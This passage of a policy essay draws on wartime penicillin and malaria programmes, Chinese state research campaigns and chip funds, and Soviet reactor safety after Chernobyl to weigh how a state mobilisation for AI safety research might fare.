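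Pfizer's plant was already running by the later date, so production cannot have depended on complete legal protection. A waiver may still be worth having, because it costs the government almost nothing and a company's lawyers can forbid it to share information even when no prosecutor would act. But a waiver risks getting companies used to cooperating. After the war, makers of newer antibiotics faced accusations of dividing the market among themselves, although Sampat does not trace this to the wartime pooling.

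Even with legal relief, some companies were unwilling to share what they knew. Sampat writes that the government forced companies to exchange technical information, some of it patented, with one another and with the state. Universities had less to lose by sharing, and scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison left their improved strains of mould unpatented and gave them to industry.

### The attempt to make penicillin artificially

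While the Peoria staff worked on moulds, chemists tried to synthesise penicillin. This looked sensible in 1941 because fermented penicillin was impure and expensive, and chemists in Britain and the United States expected to succeed soon enough to be useful. Short thinks doubts about fermentation were Richards's main reason for starting the synthesis programme.

TIME later reported that the effort involved a thousand chemists in 39 American and British laboratories and cost about $20 million. Several leading companies were already working on synthesis, so OSRD gave them contracts without funding, mainly to settle patent rights and help information flow. In November 1943 Bush asked three chemists to survey the country's laboratories and recommend which should take part. They reported two days later, and Swann suspects that they either relied on what they already knew or had started before the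 official date.

The chemists did not know the structure of the molecule they wanted to build. Early publications reported that it contained no sulphur. The Oxford team later got a positive test for sulphur but left it out of their formulas, perhaps, Swann suggests, because they trusted those publications. Abraham and Chain at Oxford proposed the right structure in late 1943, but chemists at Merck could not confirm it, and X-ray studies did so only in 1945. The British and American moulds produced different forms of penicillin, which added to the confusion. The two countries also shared too little information, and the chemists struggled to get enough penicillin for their experiments. Some of these problems support the objection that hurried research is poor, although chemists make the same kinds of mistake in peacetime.

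The US government withdrew its support in December 1945, before anyone had found a usable process. According to TIME, one wartime researcher did make penicillin but could not work out how or do it again. John Sheehan of MIT found a practical method in 1957, after nine years of work. His research and that of the British company Beecham allowed chemists to attach new parts to the core of the molecule, which led to better drugs such as ampicillin and amoxicillin. Gross and Sampat note that wartime knowledge helped later researchers, so the money was not entirely wasted.

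Fermentation and synthesis had the same government backing, many of the same companies and the same wartime urgency, but more was known about fermentation at the start. A mould already made penicillin, and the companies had to increase the yield, while synthesis depended on discoveries that nobody could schedule. This fits Martin and Halina's argument that crash programmes suit problems whose principles are known. It is better evidence than the atomic bomb because fermentation succeeded while synthesis failed under similar conditions.

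### Why fund several approaches

Richards could not have known in 1941 that fermentation would win, and if he had been free to back only one approach, he might well have chosen synthesis. Suppose that each approach has a probability *p* of working in time, and that a government funds *n* of them:

*chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each approach has a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent with two approaches and 78 per cent with three. This calculation assumes that the approaches fail for unrelated reasons. That was roughly true of fermentation and synthesis, since growing moulds and building molecules take different skills. Trying three versions of the same idea would raise the chance of success much less.

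OSRD tried an even wider range of options against malaria. Its researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Chloroquine, the most important new drug they found, arrived too late for the war. Allied soldiers instead took atabrine, an existing drug that a programme funding only new compounds would have missed. German chemists had developed it before the war, and American researchers showed in 1943 that it was safe and effective.

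However, funding a second approach can slow the first. The government was helping chemists who were trying to synthesise penicillin, and the chance that they might soon succeed reportedly discouraged companies from building fermentation plants. AI companies that expect to hand safety work to AI systems have a similar reason to delay investing in today's methods. A government can reduce this problem by promising to buy what the first approach produces, or by sharing the cost of equipment that may become obsolete. With penicillin, the government did some of both.

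### The effect after the war

OSRD closed soon after the war, but its contracts had lasting effects. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions OSRD had funded to compare later patenting in places and technologies that had received more or less of its support. They found that the wartime money started clusters of high-technology industry across the country, with more new companies and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The American Economic Association gives the example of Route 128, the road outside Boston where many early technology companies settled. Gross and Sampat also found that American invention shifted permanently towards the technologies OSRD had funded.

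They think the clusters lasted because researchers and companies attracted others to the same places. It is hard to be sure how much of this OSRD caused. OSRD chose institutions that could start at once and do the work well, and ten states received about 90 per cent of its money. Some of these places would probably have prospered anyway, and Cold War military spending later supported many of the same fields. A cluster may also grow by drawing inventors away from other places. The study is therefore better evidence that a mobilisation can redirect research for decades than that it increases total invention, but redirection would be enough for a field as small as AI safety.

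### Measurement, buyers and pooled knowledge in AI safety

The Peoria staff could rank their moulds because Heatley had devised a simple test for penicillin in weak broth. He put a sample on a plate of bacteria and measured the clear ring where the bacteria died. The test let laboratories compare results, and it let the government know what it was buying. Safety work has no such general measure. Security comes closest, because testers can count how often they steal a model or get past its restrictions. Scores for good behaviour are less reliable, since developers can train a model to do well on the test without making it safer in other situations. Heatley's test existed before the mobilisation began, which is a reason to fund better measurements of safety before a crisis.

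A government could more easily guarantee a buyer. It could pay for tests, audits and secure computing, much as governments later promised to buy COVID-19 vaccines. It could also require developers to buy them, but they might then look for the cheapest test that satisfied the rule. Army doctors wanted penicillin because it cured their patients, whereas few developers will be as eager for safety research that delays their products.

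Pooling knowledge would probably be harder for AI companies than it was for drug companies in the 1940s. The drug companies could not own the penicillin molecule, so they gave up less by sharing their methods. AI companies compete through their training methods, and the same methods often make a model both safer and more capable. Antitrust relief would allow AI companies to cooperate, but it would not give them an incentive to do so.

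OSRD's malaria programme offers a partial solution. Companies with a commercial interest to protect could submit compounds in confidence, and the final survey covered compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions. The arrangement was controversial because Bush and Richards wanted wider disclosure. A similar office could collect reports of dangerous behaviour in AI models and warn other developers without naming the source. Companies would be more willing to share these reports than their training methods, because a rival gains less from learning that a model failed than from learning how to build one.

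## China's state research campaigns, 1955 to the chip funds

The Chinese Communist Party could order scientists to transfer, while the US government had to recruit its physicists and persuade its drug companies. Chinese officials call their way of concentrating people, money and factories on a state goal the *whole-of-nation system* (*juguo tizhi*). *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025), a report for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, quotes President Xi Jinping telling leading scientists in 2016 that the country's greatest advantage was its ability to "concentrate our efforts on doing big things". Under this system, China quickly built nuclear weapons and discovered one of the most important malaria drugs, but it has had less success with computer chips.

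### Two bombs, one satellite

China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. The government later called its early nuclear weapons, missile and satellite programmes "two bombs, one satellite".

The party had few physicists and distrusted the ones it had, many of whom had trained in the West. Wang (2015), in *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, describes a campaign of 1951–52 to reform the thinking of intellectuals. The campaign drove four people to suicide at the Shanghai branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including a senior chemist and his wife. Party leaders expected Soviet experts to supply the technology, so they saw little need for their own scientists. The decision to build the bomb helped change their minds, and in December 1955 the government gathered more than 200 scientists and engineers in Beijing to begin a twelve-year research plan.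 Wang argues that the plan was a compromise, both between leaders who disagreed about how far to trust experts and between the party and the scientists. Standard Chinese accounts instead present it as the work of united, far-sighted leaders.

The Soviet Union gave China considerable help at first. According to the Wilson Center, it supplied a research reactor and a particle accelerator between 1954 and 1957, helped look for uranium and trained Chinese specialists. In 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb, but in June 1959 it said it would not send one. China named its first bomb "596" after the year and month of that refusal.

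Even China's government found it hard to move experts out of their existing jobs. In the *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (1955), the premier complained that officials had long been trying to transfer a physicist who was a deputy dean at Zhejiang University, and said they would now have to issue an order. He asked the ministries to recommend specialists and not to hide them.

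By 1961 the orders were very specific. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) assigned 86 senior researchers and engineers, 14 heads of factories and mines and 78 other officials to the nuclear ministry, all to be in post by October, less than three months later. Other ministries had to hand over two technical schools, several factories and an experienced team of shaft-sinkers, and the trade unions had to hand over a sanatorium. The Health Ministry had to set up a radiation protection office and transfer about 20 medical researchers and 30 senior doctors. The party therefore treated radiation protection as part of the mobilisation, although the order does not show how well workers were protected.

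JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), a US government translation of China's official nuclear history, describes how the authorities gathered scientists from across the country for a weapons institute in Beijing. The institute had no test site, so it borrowed an army firing range. China also had to make a uranium compound that the Soviet Union had agreed to supply. Chemists designed and built a crude plant for one stage of the process in three months, while work continued on the permanent factory. Managers called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse". The approach was sensible because the crude plants also trained the permanent factory's staff, though the official historians had every reason to flatter the programme.

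In November 1962 the party set up a Central Special Commission to speed up work on the atomic bomb. According to Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, its members were Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, who together could settle most disputes over staff and materials. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a 2019 book by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, says a special telephone line linked Zhou's office to the test site. When the commission could not agree whether to test in October 1964 or the following spring, Mao Zedong chose the earlier date because the bomb would "scare people". Zhou allowed only eight people to know the timing.

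China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in October 1966 and launched a satellite in April 1970. Historians usually date its first hydrogen bomb test to 17 June 1967, 32 months after the atomic test. Zhang counts a smaller test in December 1966, which would cut the interval to 26 months. The United States took more than seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test.

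China's nuclear weapons programme drew resources away from other work. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines of July 1958 under which "any other projects for our country's reconstruction will have to take second place". The programme kept its priority through the famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people. Work on the bomb's uranium alone occupied more than 20 national departments and 900 factories, according to The World of Chinese's *Factory 221* (2015). The nuclear ministry even halted construction of its own plutonium plants to finish the uranium plant sooner, and the state left a submarine reactor out of its building plans. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, which American analysts wrote in July 1963 working mainly from aerial photographs, describes a broad programme that diverted China's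 limited scientific resources from the rest of the economy.

### The search for the hydrogen bomb

Chinese physicists had to discover the principle of the hydrogen bomb themselves. In December 1960 the nuclear ministry set up a small theory group at a separate institute to avoid distracting the people working on the atomic bomb. The physicist Yu Min joined a month later, and the group grew to nearly 40 people.

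Zhang describes several years of failed attempts. In 1963 the weapons institute started from the Soviet "layer cake" design, which alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel. After about a year it concluded that this design could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. Yu's group had its own model, but simulations showed that the reaction would always consume more energy than it produced. Some staff then got special permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945. They found one relevant sentence, which credited Edward Teller with a "brilliant idea" but did not explain it.

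The ministry merged the two groups in January 1965, and a deputy minister visited every week to urge them on. Late that year Yu's team, using a computer in Shanghai, found a design that worked.

This success weakens Martin and Halina's argument that crash programmes suit only problems whose principles are known, because the Chinese physicists did not know the principle of the hydrogen bomb. But they knew that the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hydrogen bombs, so they could be sure that a solution existed. They had also agreed that success meant an explosion equal to more than a million tons of TNT, with over 30 per cent of the energy from fusion. Alignment researchers cannot be sure that a solution exists, and they have not agreed what would count as one.

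### Persecution during the Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political violence in which intellectuals were a frequent target. Zhou drew up a list of people to protect, including the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, but it did not cover everyone who mattered to the weapons programmes. In 1968 members of a rival political faction beat the rocket materials expert Yao Tongbin to death, and Zhao Jiuzhang, a leader of the satellite work, killed himself. By September 1971 the campaign had affected more than 4,000 staff at the nuclear weapons centre in Qinghai, in the north-west. More than 40 of them killed themselves, and the authorities executed five.

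Projects also stalled. China had restarted work on its submarine reactor in 1965, but according to JPRS, after two years builders had completed only the earthworks for the main building and none of the 14 main laboratories. Progress resumed after the military leadership intervened in 1967 and Mao sent soldiers to help in 1968. The leaders who could give the project everything it needed had also started the campaign that was disrupting it, and the scientists had no court or newspaper to appeal to. Advocates of centralised state mobilisation tend to omit this risk.

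### Project 523

Project 523 began on 23 May 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, and was named after that date. Malaria was disabling large parts of North Vietnam's army, and the parasite had become resistant to the usual drugs. *Artemisinin Antimalarials* records that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, asked Zhou for new treatments that month. About 600 people attended the first meeting. The project recruited more than 500 scientists, and *The molecular and cellular action properties of artemisinins* reports that more than 50 institutes took part. *A Brief History of Qinghaosu* (White, Hien and Nosten, 2015) recounts that the scientists searched both modern chemistry and traditional medicine. The US Army ran a similar search for its own soldiers and tested more than 200,000 compounds.

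The chemist Tu Youyou led a group in Beijing that worked on traditional remedies. Liao (2009), in *Discovery of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu)*, reports that the group investigated more than 2,000 herbal preparations and picked out 640 that might act against malaria. It then tested more than 380 extracts, from about 200 herbs, on infected rodents. An extract of sweet wormwood (*Artemisia annua*) looked promising, but the result was hard to repeat.

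Tu found a possible explanation in a handbook of emergency remedies from about AD 340. Its author, Ge Hong, told patients to soak the plant in water, wring it out and drink the juice. Herbalists usually boiled their remedies, and Tu suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient. Her group switched to ether, a solvent that boils at about 35°C, and kept the temperature low. In October 1971 the new extract cleared the parasites from infected mice and monkeys.

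Tu and two colleagues took the extract themselves to check that it was safe. In 1972 they reported a trial in which 21 patients recovered, and they isolated the active substance, artemisinin, the same year. Tablets of the purified drug worked poorly because the drug barely dissolved, so they put it in capsules. Groups in Yunnan and Shandong separately isolated artemisinin in 1973, and chemists in Shanghai worked out its structure in 1975. *Natural Products That Changed Society* wrongly calls Tu the manager of the whole programme; she led one of many groups. She shared the Nobel Prize in 2015, and some other participants disputed how much credit she deserved.

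The army's backing let this work continue while the government closed universities and sent academics to do farm labour. Participants later said the project saved many scientists from persecution. A chemist was probably better off in Project 523 than outside it, although the deaths in Qinghai show that military status did not guarantee safety.

Secrecy also did less harm to the research than compartmentalisation had at Oak Ridge. Members could not publish, but they could share results within the project's working groups. The Beijing group learned from colleagues in Yunnan that plants from Sichuan were a much better source of the drug than local ones.

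Project 523 is good evidence that state-directed research need not be poor. Besides artemisinin, its chemists made several synthetic drugs, and *From bark to weed* (Faurant, 2011) notes that doctors now combine artemisinin drugs with synthetic ones as the first treatment for malaria. But the project's scientists worked for more than four years before they had an extract that reliably cured mice. A government that began a similar search when dangerous AI was a year or two away would probably finish too late.

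### Why the drug took thirty years to spread

Most malaria patients outside Asia had to wait decades for artemisinin.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Tu's group cures infected mice and monkeys |
| 1977 | Chinese chemists publish the structure, in Chinese |
| 1979 | The first paper in English appears, under a collective name |
| 1981 | Foreign experts attend a conference on the drug in Beijing; Project 523 ends |
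| 1982 | *The Lancet* publishes a trial by Chinese researchers and a foreign colleague |
| 1999 | The Swiss company Novartis obtains international rights to a combination of artemether, an artemisinin derivative, and lumefantrine |
| 2001 | The World Health Organization recommends artemisinin combinations where older drugs are failing |

Secrecy accounts for at most eight of the thirty years, counting from the first effective extract to the English paper. Even eight years overstates its effect, because the chemists did not know the structure until 1975 and could not have published it earlier. Secrecy had some effect after 1979, since China still kept most foreign scientists out of the research.

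Other causes probably explain most of the delay. Chloroquine, the standard drug, was very cheap and still worked in much of Africa in the 1980s. Chinese factories did not yet meet international manufacturing standards. China had no patent law until 1985, and the structure had been public for years by then, so foreign companies had little reason to invest in the original molecule. Malaria also tended to return in patients who took artemisinin alone, so doctors needed to pair it with a second drug. In 1981, the year the project closed, the military researcher Zhou Yiqing began to develop the combination that Novartis later sold, and he worked on it alone for four years. Hundreds of scientists had taken part in the search for the drug, but the state lost interest in the slower work of turning it into a good medicine.

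AI safety could suffer from a similar gap. If a state project found a reliable way to control advanced models, foreign developers would need to learn of it, trust it and be able to afford it. Publishing the method would only let them learn of it, and the critical period might be over before they trusted it and could afford it.

### The chip funds

After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping moved money from weapons to economic growth, and the strategic research programmes lost their privileges. The government later returned to large campaigns, but by then it could also use markets and private companies. Its most expensive attempt to combine these with state money has been in semiconductors.

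In September 2014 the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It buys shares in chip companies but does not assign people to them. The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies provided about 139 billion yuan for the first round, followed by 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total is close to $100 billion, and local governments have added many billions more. Planners wanted China to make 70 per cent of the chips it used by 2025. Industry estimates put the share in 2021 at about a sixth, even counting foreign-owned factories in China.

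The best-known failure was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, which promised to invest 128 billion yuan in a factory for advanced chips. Its founders had no real experience of the industry when they set it up in 2017. A district government in Wuhan backed them with money and land, and the founders hired Chiang Shang-yi, a respected former executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, to run the company. In December 2019 they held a ceremony for the arrival of an expensive Dutch lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, and within weeks they pledged it to a bank as collateral for a loan. The district reported in 2020 that the money was running out. It took over the company that November and dismissed the staff early in 2021, without HSMC ever having sold a chip.

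HSMC's backers were local and did not include the national fund, but the fund had its own problems. In July 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of the fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and of Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group whose businesses had received some of the fund's money, failed to repay its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. Cheung adds that Jin Zhuanglong, the minister in charge of industrial policy, lost his post at the end of 2024, reportedly over suspected corruption.

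Still, the money bought some progress. Yangtze Memory, also in Wuhan, received early support from the fund, and by 2022 it was making memory chips close to the best in the world. In 2023 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which the fund had also backed, supplied an advanced processor for a Huawei phone despite American export controls on chipmaking equipment. TSMC had begun mass production with similar technology about five years earlier. Cheung cites a 2019 study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering that put integrated circuits among the five industries in which China was furthest behind. A later assessment forecast that all five would still be behind in 2030.

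Of the two Wuhan companies, Yangtze Memory grew out of an existing chipmaker with a working factory and experienced engineers, while HSMC had to create everything at once. The district officials who wanted a chip industry could not judge whether HSMC was capable of this. A government that suddenly offered billions for AI safety would attract applicants like HSMC, and would find them harder to catch because safety research has no test as simple as asking a company to produce a chip.

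### The "new" whole-of-nation system

The Chinese leadership has tried to fix some of these weaknesses. In 2019 the party's Central Committee called for a "new whole-of-nation system", and in September 2022 a commission under Xi adopted a detailed plan for it. Cheung describes two main changes. Under Mao, the state usually gave a project to a single research organisation, but it now invites teams from different industries to compete to take part. It also wants companies and markets to supply more of the money.

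Much of the work falls to innovation consortia, which are alliances of companies, universities and research institutes. The central government has set up about two dozen, in fields such as industrial software, carbon fibre and advanced materials. State-owned companies lead them, and private firms can join as members. Thousands of looser local consortia also exist, mostly with commercial aims.

In 2023 the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to direct the whole effort. The commission sets research strategy, chooses major national projects and coordinates the national laboratories. Its director is Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top leadership who spent much of his early career at a materials research institute. The science ministry serves as the commission's office and also manages the new whole-of-nation system. Cheung sees in the commission a return to the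 centralised control of the 1960s, but its job is much harder than that of Zhou's commission, which dealt with a few weapons projects in a closed economy. The new commission oversees a huge research system with many competing ministries and thousands of companies.

Nobody outside the government can say much about how well it works. The party has not published a full list of members, and it did not announce the first meeting. Cheung treats the weapons in Beijing's September 2025 military parade as showing what the revised system can do. This is weak evidence, because a parade does not show how reliable the weapons are or what they cost, and the old system was already good at making weapons.

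### Which tasks suited the system

The bomb, the satellite and the malaria drug had a single customer, the state, which cared little about price. Scientists could also find out fairly quickly whether they had succeeded, by seeing whether the bomb exploded or the mice recovered. None of these tasks became harder over time, so an atomic bomb that would have been good enough in 1960 was still good enough in 1964.

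By the time a Chinese company matches a foreign chip, its competitors have usually produced a better one. Customers also expect low prices and very few defects. Cheung notes that China made few of the strategic weapons it designed under Mao, because innovation rarely extended to manufacturing. This weakness hardly mattered for a nuclear deterrent, but it would bankrupt a chip company.

The system has also been better at building research facilities than at making them excellent. Cheung reports that China had 33 large scientific facilities in 2010 and expected to have about 75 by the end of 2025, more than any other country, but only a handful were world-class. He thinks China needs another ten or twenty years to build a first-rate system for original research.

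China's record, like that of the Manhattan Project, suggests that a mobilisation for AI safety would work best for security and testing. Alignment looks more like chipmaking, because a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. It would also be harder to manage than chipmaking, because chip buyers soon notice a bad product, while users of a badly aligned model might not.

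## Soviet reactor safety before and after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material escaped for about ten days. The Soviet government sent soldiers, miners and scientists to contain the damage, and directed its research institutes to make the country's similar reactors safer. This mobilisation is the closest precedent for what advocates of a centralised state hope for in AI, because its purpose was safety. It made those reactors much safer within a few years, but Soviet engineers had known about the worst faults long before the accident.

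### Two faults in the RBMK

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a type Soviet engineers designed in the mid-1960s. Graphite in the core slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and water carries the heat away, boiling into steam that drives the turbines. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, no other power reactors combine graphite with water cooling.

The first fault was that boiling increased the reactor's power. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so when more of the water boiled, more neutrons were left to split uranium, and the power rose and boiled still more water. Engineers call this a *positive void coefficient*, a "void" being a steam bubble. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, as the graphite did here, so losing it weakens the chain reaction.

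Operators can control a reactor only because a small share of its neutrons, less than 1 per cent, appear after a delay. Physicists call this share β (beta). If a disturbance boosts the chain reaction by more than β, the power can multiply within a fraction of a second. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group (INSAG), reprints two Soviet investigations of what went wrong. The designers had calculated that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its water, but later calculations showed that this loss would boost the chain reaction by about 5β.

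The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* notes that a new core had a negative void coefficient, but the coefficient became positive as the fuel aged and the staff removed the new core's extra neutron absorbers. The designers accepted this to get more energy from each load of fuel.

The second fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction when they enter the core. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power there rose before the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

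This mattered little if enough rods were already partly inserted. The rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core, but the operators thought this was meant to keep the power even across a core almost 12 metres wide. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on the reserve. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

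On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The reactor's power fell almost to zero during the preparations. The staff withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it again, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. A later calculation put the reserve at eight rods. At 1.23 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later the excess-power alarms went off.

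### What engineers knew beforehand

In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad power station, the first with RBMKs, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But according to the Soviet investigation in the IAEA report, a commission of the ministry responsible for the design understood that the reactor's own characteristics had caused the accident. In 1976 it asked the institutes to check whether the shutdown system was adequate, and the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific supervisor of the design, wanted an additional, faster one. Ten years later no RBMK had such a system, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

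Engineers measured the control rod effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and also measured it at Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. That December the Kurchatov Institute warned that "a more thorough analysis" would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed new rods and, until they were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw.

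In February 1984 the chief designer told every RBMK plant that he intended to set this limit at 150 of the 211 rods. He never imposed it, and INSAG concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The limit might not have been enough, since it would have allowed a reserve of only three to five rods.

Secrecy was only one reason nobody explained the danger to the operators. The ministry that designed the reactors also made nuclear weapons and was used to telling outsiders very little. But the 1984 letter did reach the plants, and INSAG found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The designers had not studied how the reactor behaved at low power, so they may not have understood how bad the result could be. They had also come to rely on written instructions because military reactors had run for years without accidents.

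The safety inspectors were in no position to insist on repairs. Until 1984, their committee belonged to the same ministry as the reactor designers. RBMKs also supplied about half of Soviet nuclear electricity, so shutting them down for repairs would have been very expensive.

### How INSAG-7 revised INSAG-1

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. The delegation blamed an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff and did not mention the rod fault. INSAG found this account plausible and repeated much of it in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1.

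Some Soviet scientists had already blamed the reactor's design. Five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the control rods and the void coefficient were at fault. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May, and experts at the power ministry agreed with him later that month. But Aleksandrov was in effect judging his own institute's work when he chaired two meetings in June that blamed the accident entirely on the plant's staff.

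The Vienna meeting gave foreign scientists data on the control rods and the reactor's condition. Some found that the void effect alone could hardly explain such a fast power surge, so they looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods were a cause, and Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

INSAG-7, INSAG's second report on Chernobyl, published by the IAEA in 1992, shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the wider system of regulation. Several of the alleged violations had broken no rule. The operators were allowed to run the reactor below 700 megawatts and use all eight main pumps, and they had permission to switch off the emergency cooling system. INSAG-1, the first report, had also claimed that an automatic shutdown the operators disabled would have saved the reactor, but INSAG now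 thought the shutdown might have destroyed it slightly earlier.

INSAG still faulted the staff for letting the rod reserve fall too low and for changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping, when they could not reach the planned power. It could not be certain what started the surge. Three Soviet computer models gave peaks between 3.5 and 80 times the initial power, and none reproduced the timing of the alarms. INSAG thought this uncertainty hardly mattered, since several of the reactor's weaknesses could have caused a similar accident.

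Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, thought INSAG-7 was still wrong. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the high flow of water had not made it boil at the bottom of the core. Nikolai Shteynberg, who chaired one of the Soviet investigations, had also worked at Chernobyl and may have sympathised with its staff. But the designers' own letters support his main finding, that they knew about the flaw in the rods and did not correct it.

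### The mobilisation after April 1986

A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, reached the area on the evening after the explosion. Buses began to evacuate Pripyat, a nearby town of almost 50,000 people, about 36 hours after the accident. Within days, a group of senior party leaders under the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, was directing the response and could call on any ministry for people and equipment.

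Helicopter crews dropped thousands of tonnes of sand, lead and boron on the destroyed reactor, though much of it missed the core. Miners dug a tunnel underneath for a cooling system that turned out not to be needed. Remote-controlled machines broke down on the most radioactive roofs, so the army sent more than 3,000 men to clear the debris by hand, most for no more than a few minutes each. By the end of November, workers had enclosed the reactor in a concrete and steel shell.

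About 600,000 people received official status as *liquidators*, or clean-up workers. Roughly 240,000 of them worked near the reactor in 1986 and 1987, when radiation levels were highest, and many were conscripts or reservists who had little choice. Two workers died on the night of the explosion. Doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 plant staff and emergency workers, of whom 28 died within four months. Estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely because researchers can't distinguish most of these cancers from those with other causes. A group of UN agencies projected up to about 4,000 such deaths among the people most exposed.

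The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's design institute, the pump designers and a nuclear institute in Kiev took part in the research effort. Physicists built new computer models of the core, and psychologists studied the Chernobyl staff and found them no worse than staff at other plants. In 1988 the Academy of Sciences founded a new institute for nuclear safety.

The government announced the main changes to the other RBMKs within a month and a half of the accident. Staff were to put 30 extra absorbers into each core, a number later raised to at least 80, and to keep the control rods at least 1.2 metres inside it. Engineers then replaced the rods with a design that left no water beneath the graphite. They also built a separate fast shutdown system, tested it at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987–88, and had installed it in every operating RBMK by 1991. The values below come from the IAEA report.

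| Feature | April 1986 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Boost from losing all cooling water | about 5β | about 1β |
| Normal reserve of rods in the core | 26–30 | 43–48 |
| Reserve at which operators must shut down | 15 | 30 |
| Time for the rods to go fully in | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown rods | none | 24, effective in under 2.5 seconds |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% (change still under way in 1991) |
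| Lowest power for steady running | no limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

The fast rods could reduce reactivity by more than 2β, enough to outweigh the increase from losing all the water. INSAG took most of these figures from Soviet officials, but Kubarev (1993) also reports measurements from reactors after the changes. No RBMK has had a comparable accident since, and seven were still running at the end of 2025.

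This was fast for an industry that normally takes years to modify a reactor. The Soviet state could order the changes, while a private owner might have argued for years about who should pay for richer fuel and new rods. But the engineers could move so quickly largely because they had proposed most of the remedies before the accident, including longer absorbers and an independent fast shutdown system.

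As with penicillin, work went quickly where the principles were already known and more slowly where it required new understanding. Shteynberg's commission complained in 1991 that computer modelling of the accident was proceeding "extremely slowly" and had a low priority. No Soviet scientific organisation had yet published a full, well-supported account of the causes.

Most of the harm caused by the Soviet response came from the clean-up, which had to happen near an open reactor. The changes to the other reactors harmed few people, if any. An AI mobilisation would not need to expose conscripts to radiation, so the casualties are a poor argument against it, though they are a better reason to act on warnings before an accident.

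### The American response to Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, seven years before Chernobyl, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. According to Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, the commission found that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards. The utilities that ran the plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

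INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants. The teams include operators of similar plants, who examine each other's practices, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*. Once a year, the chief executives meet privately and see their companies ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

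The utilities accepted this because they expected an accident at one plant to damage them all. They also had help from a state programme. By 1990, nine of INPO's top eleven executives had served in the Navy's nuclear programme, according to a former chief executive writing for the Naval Submarine League.

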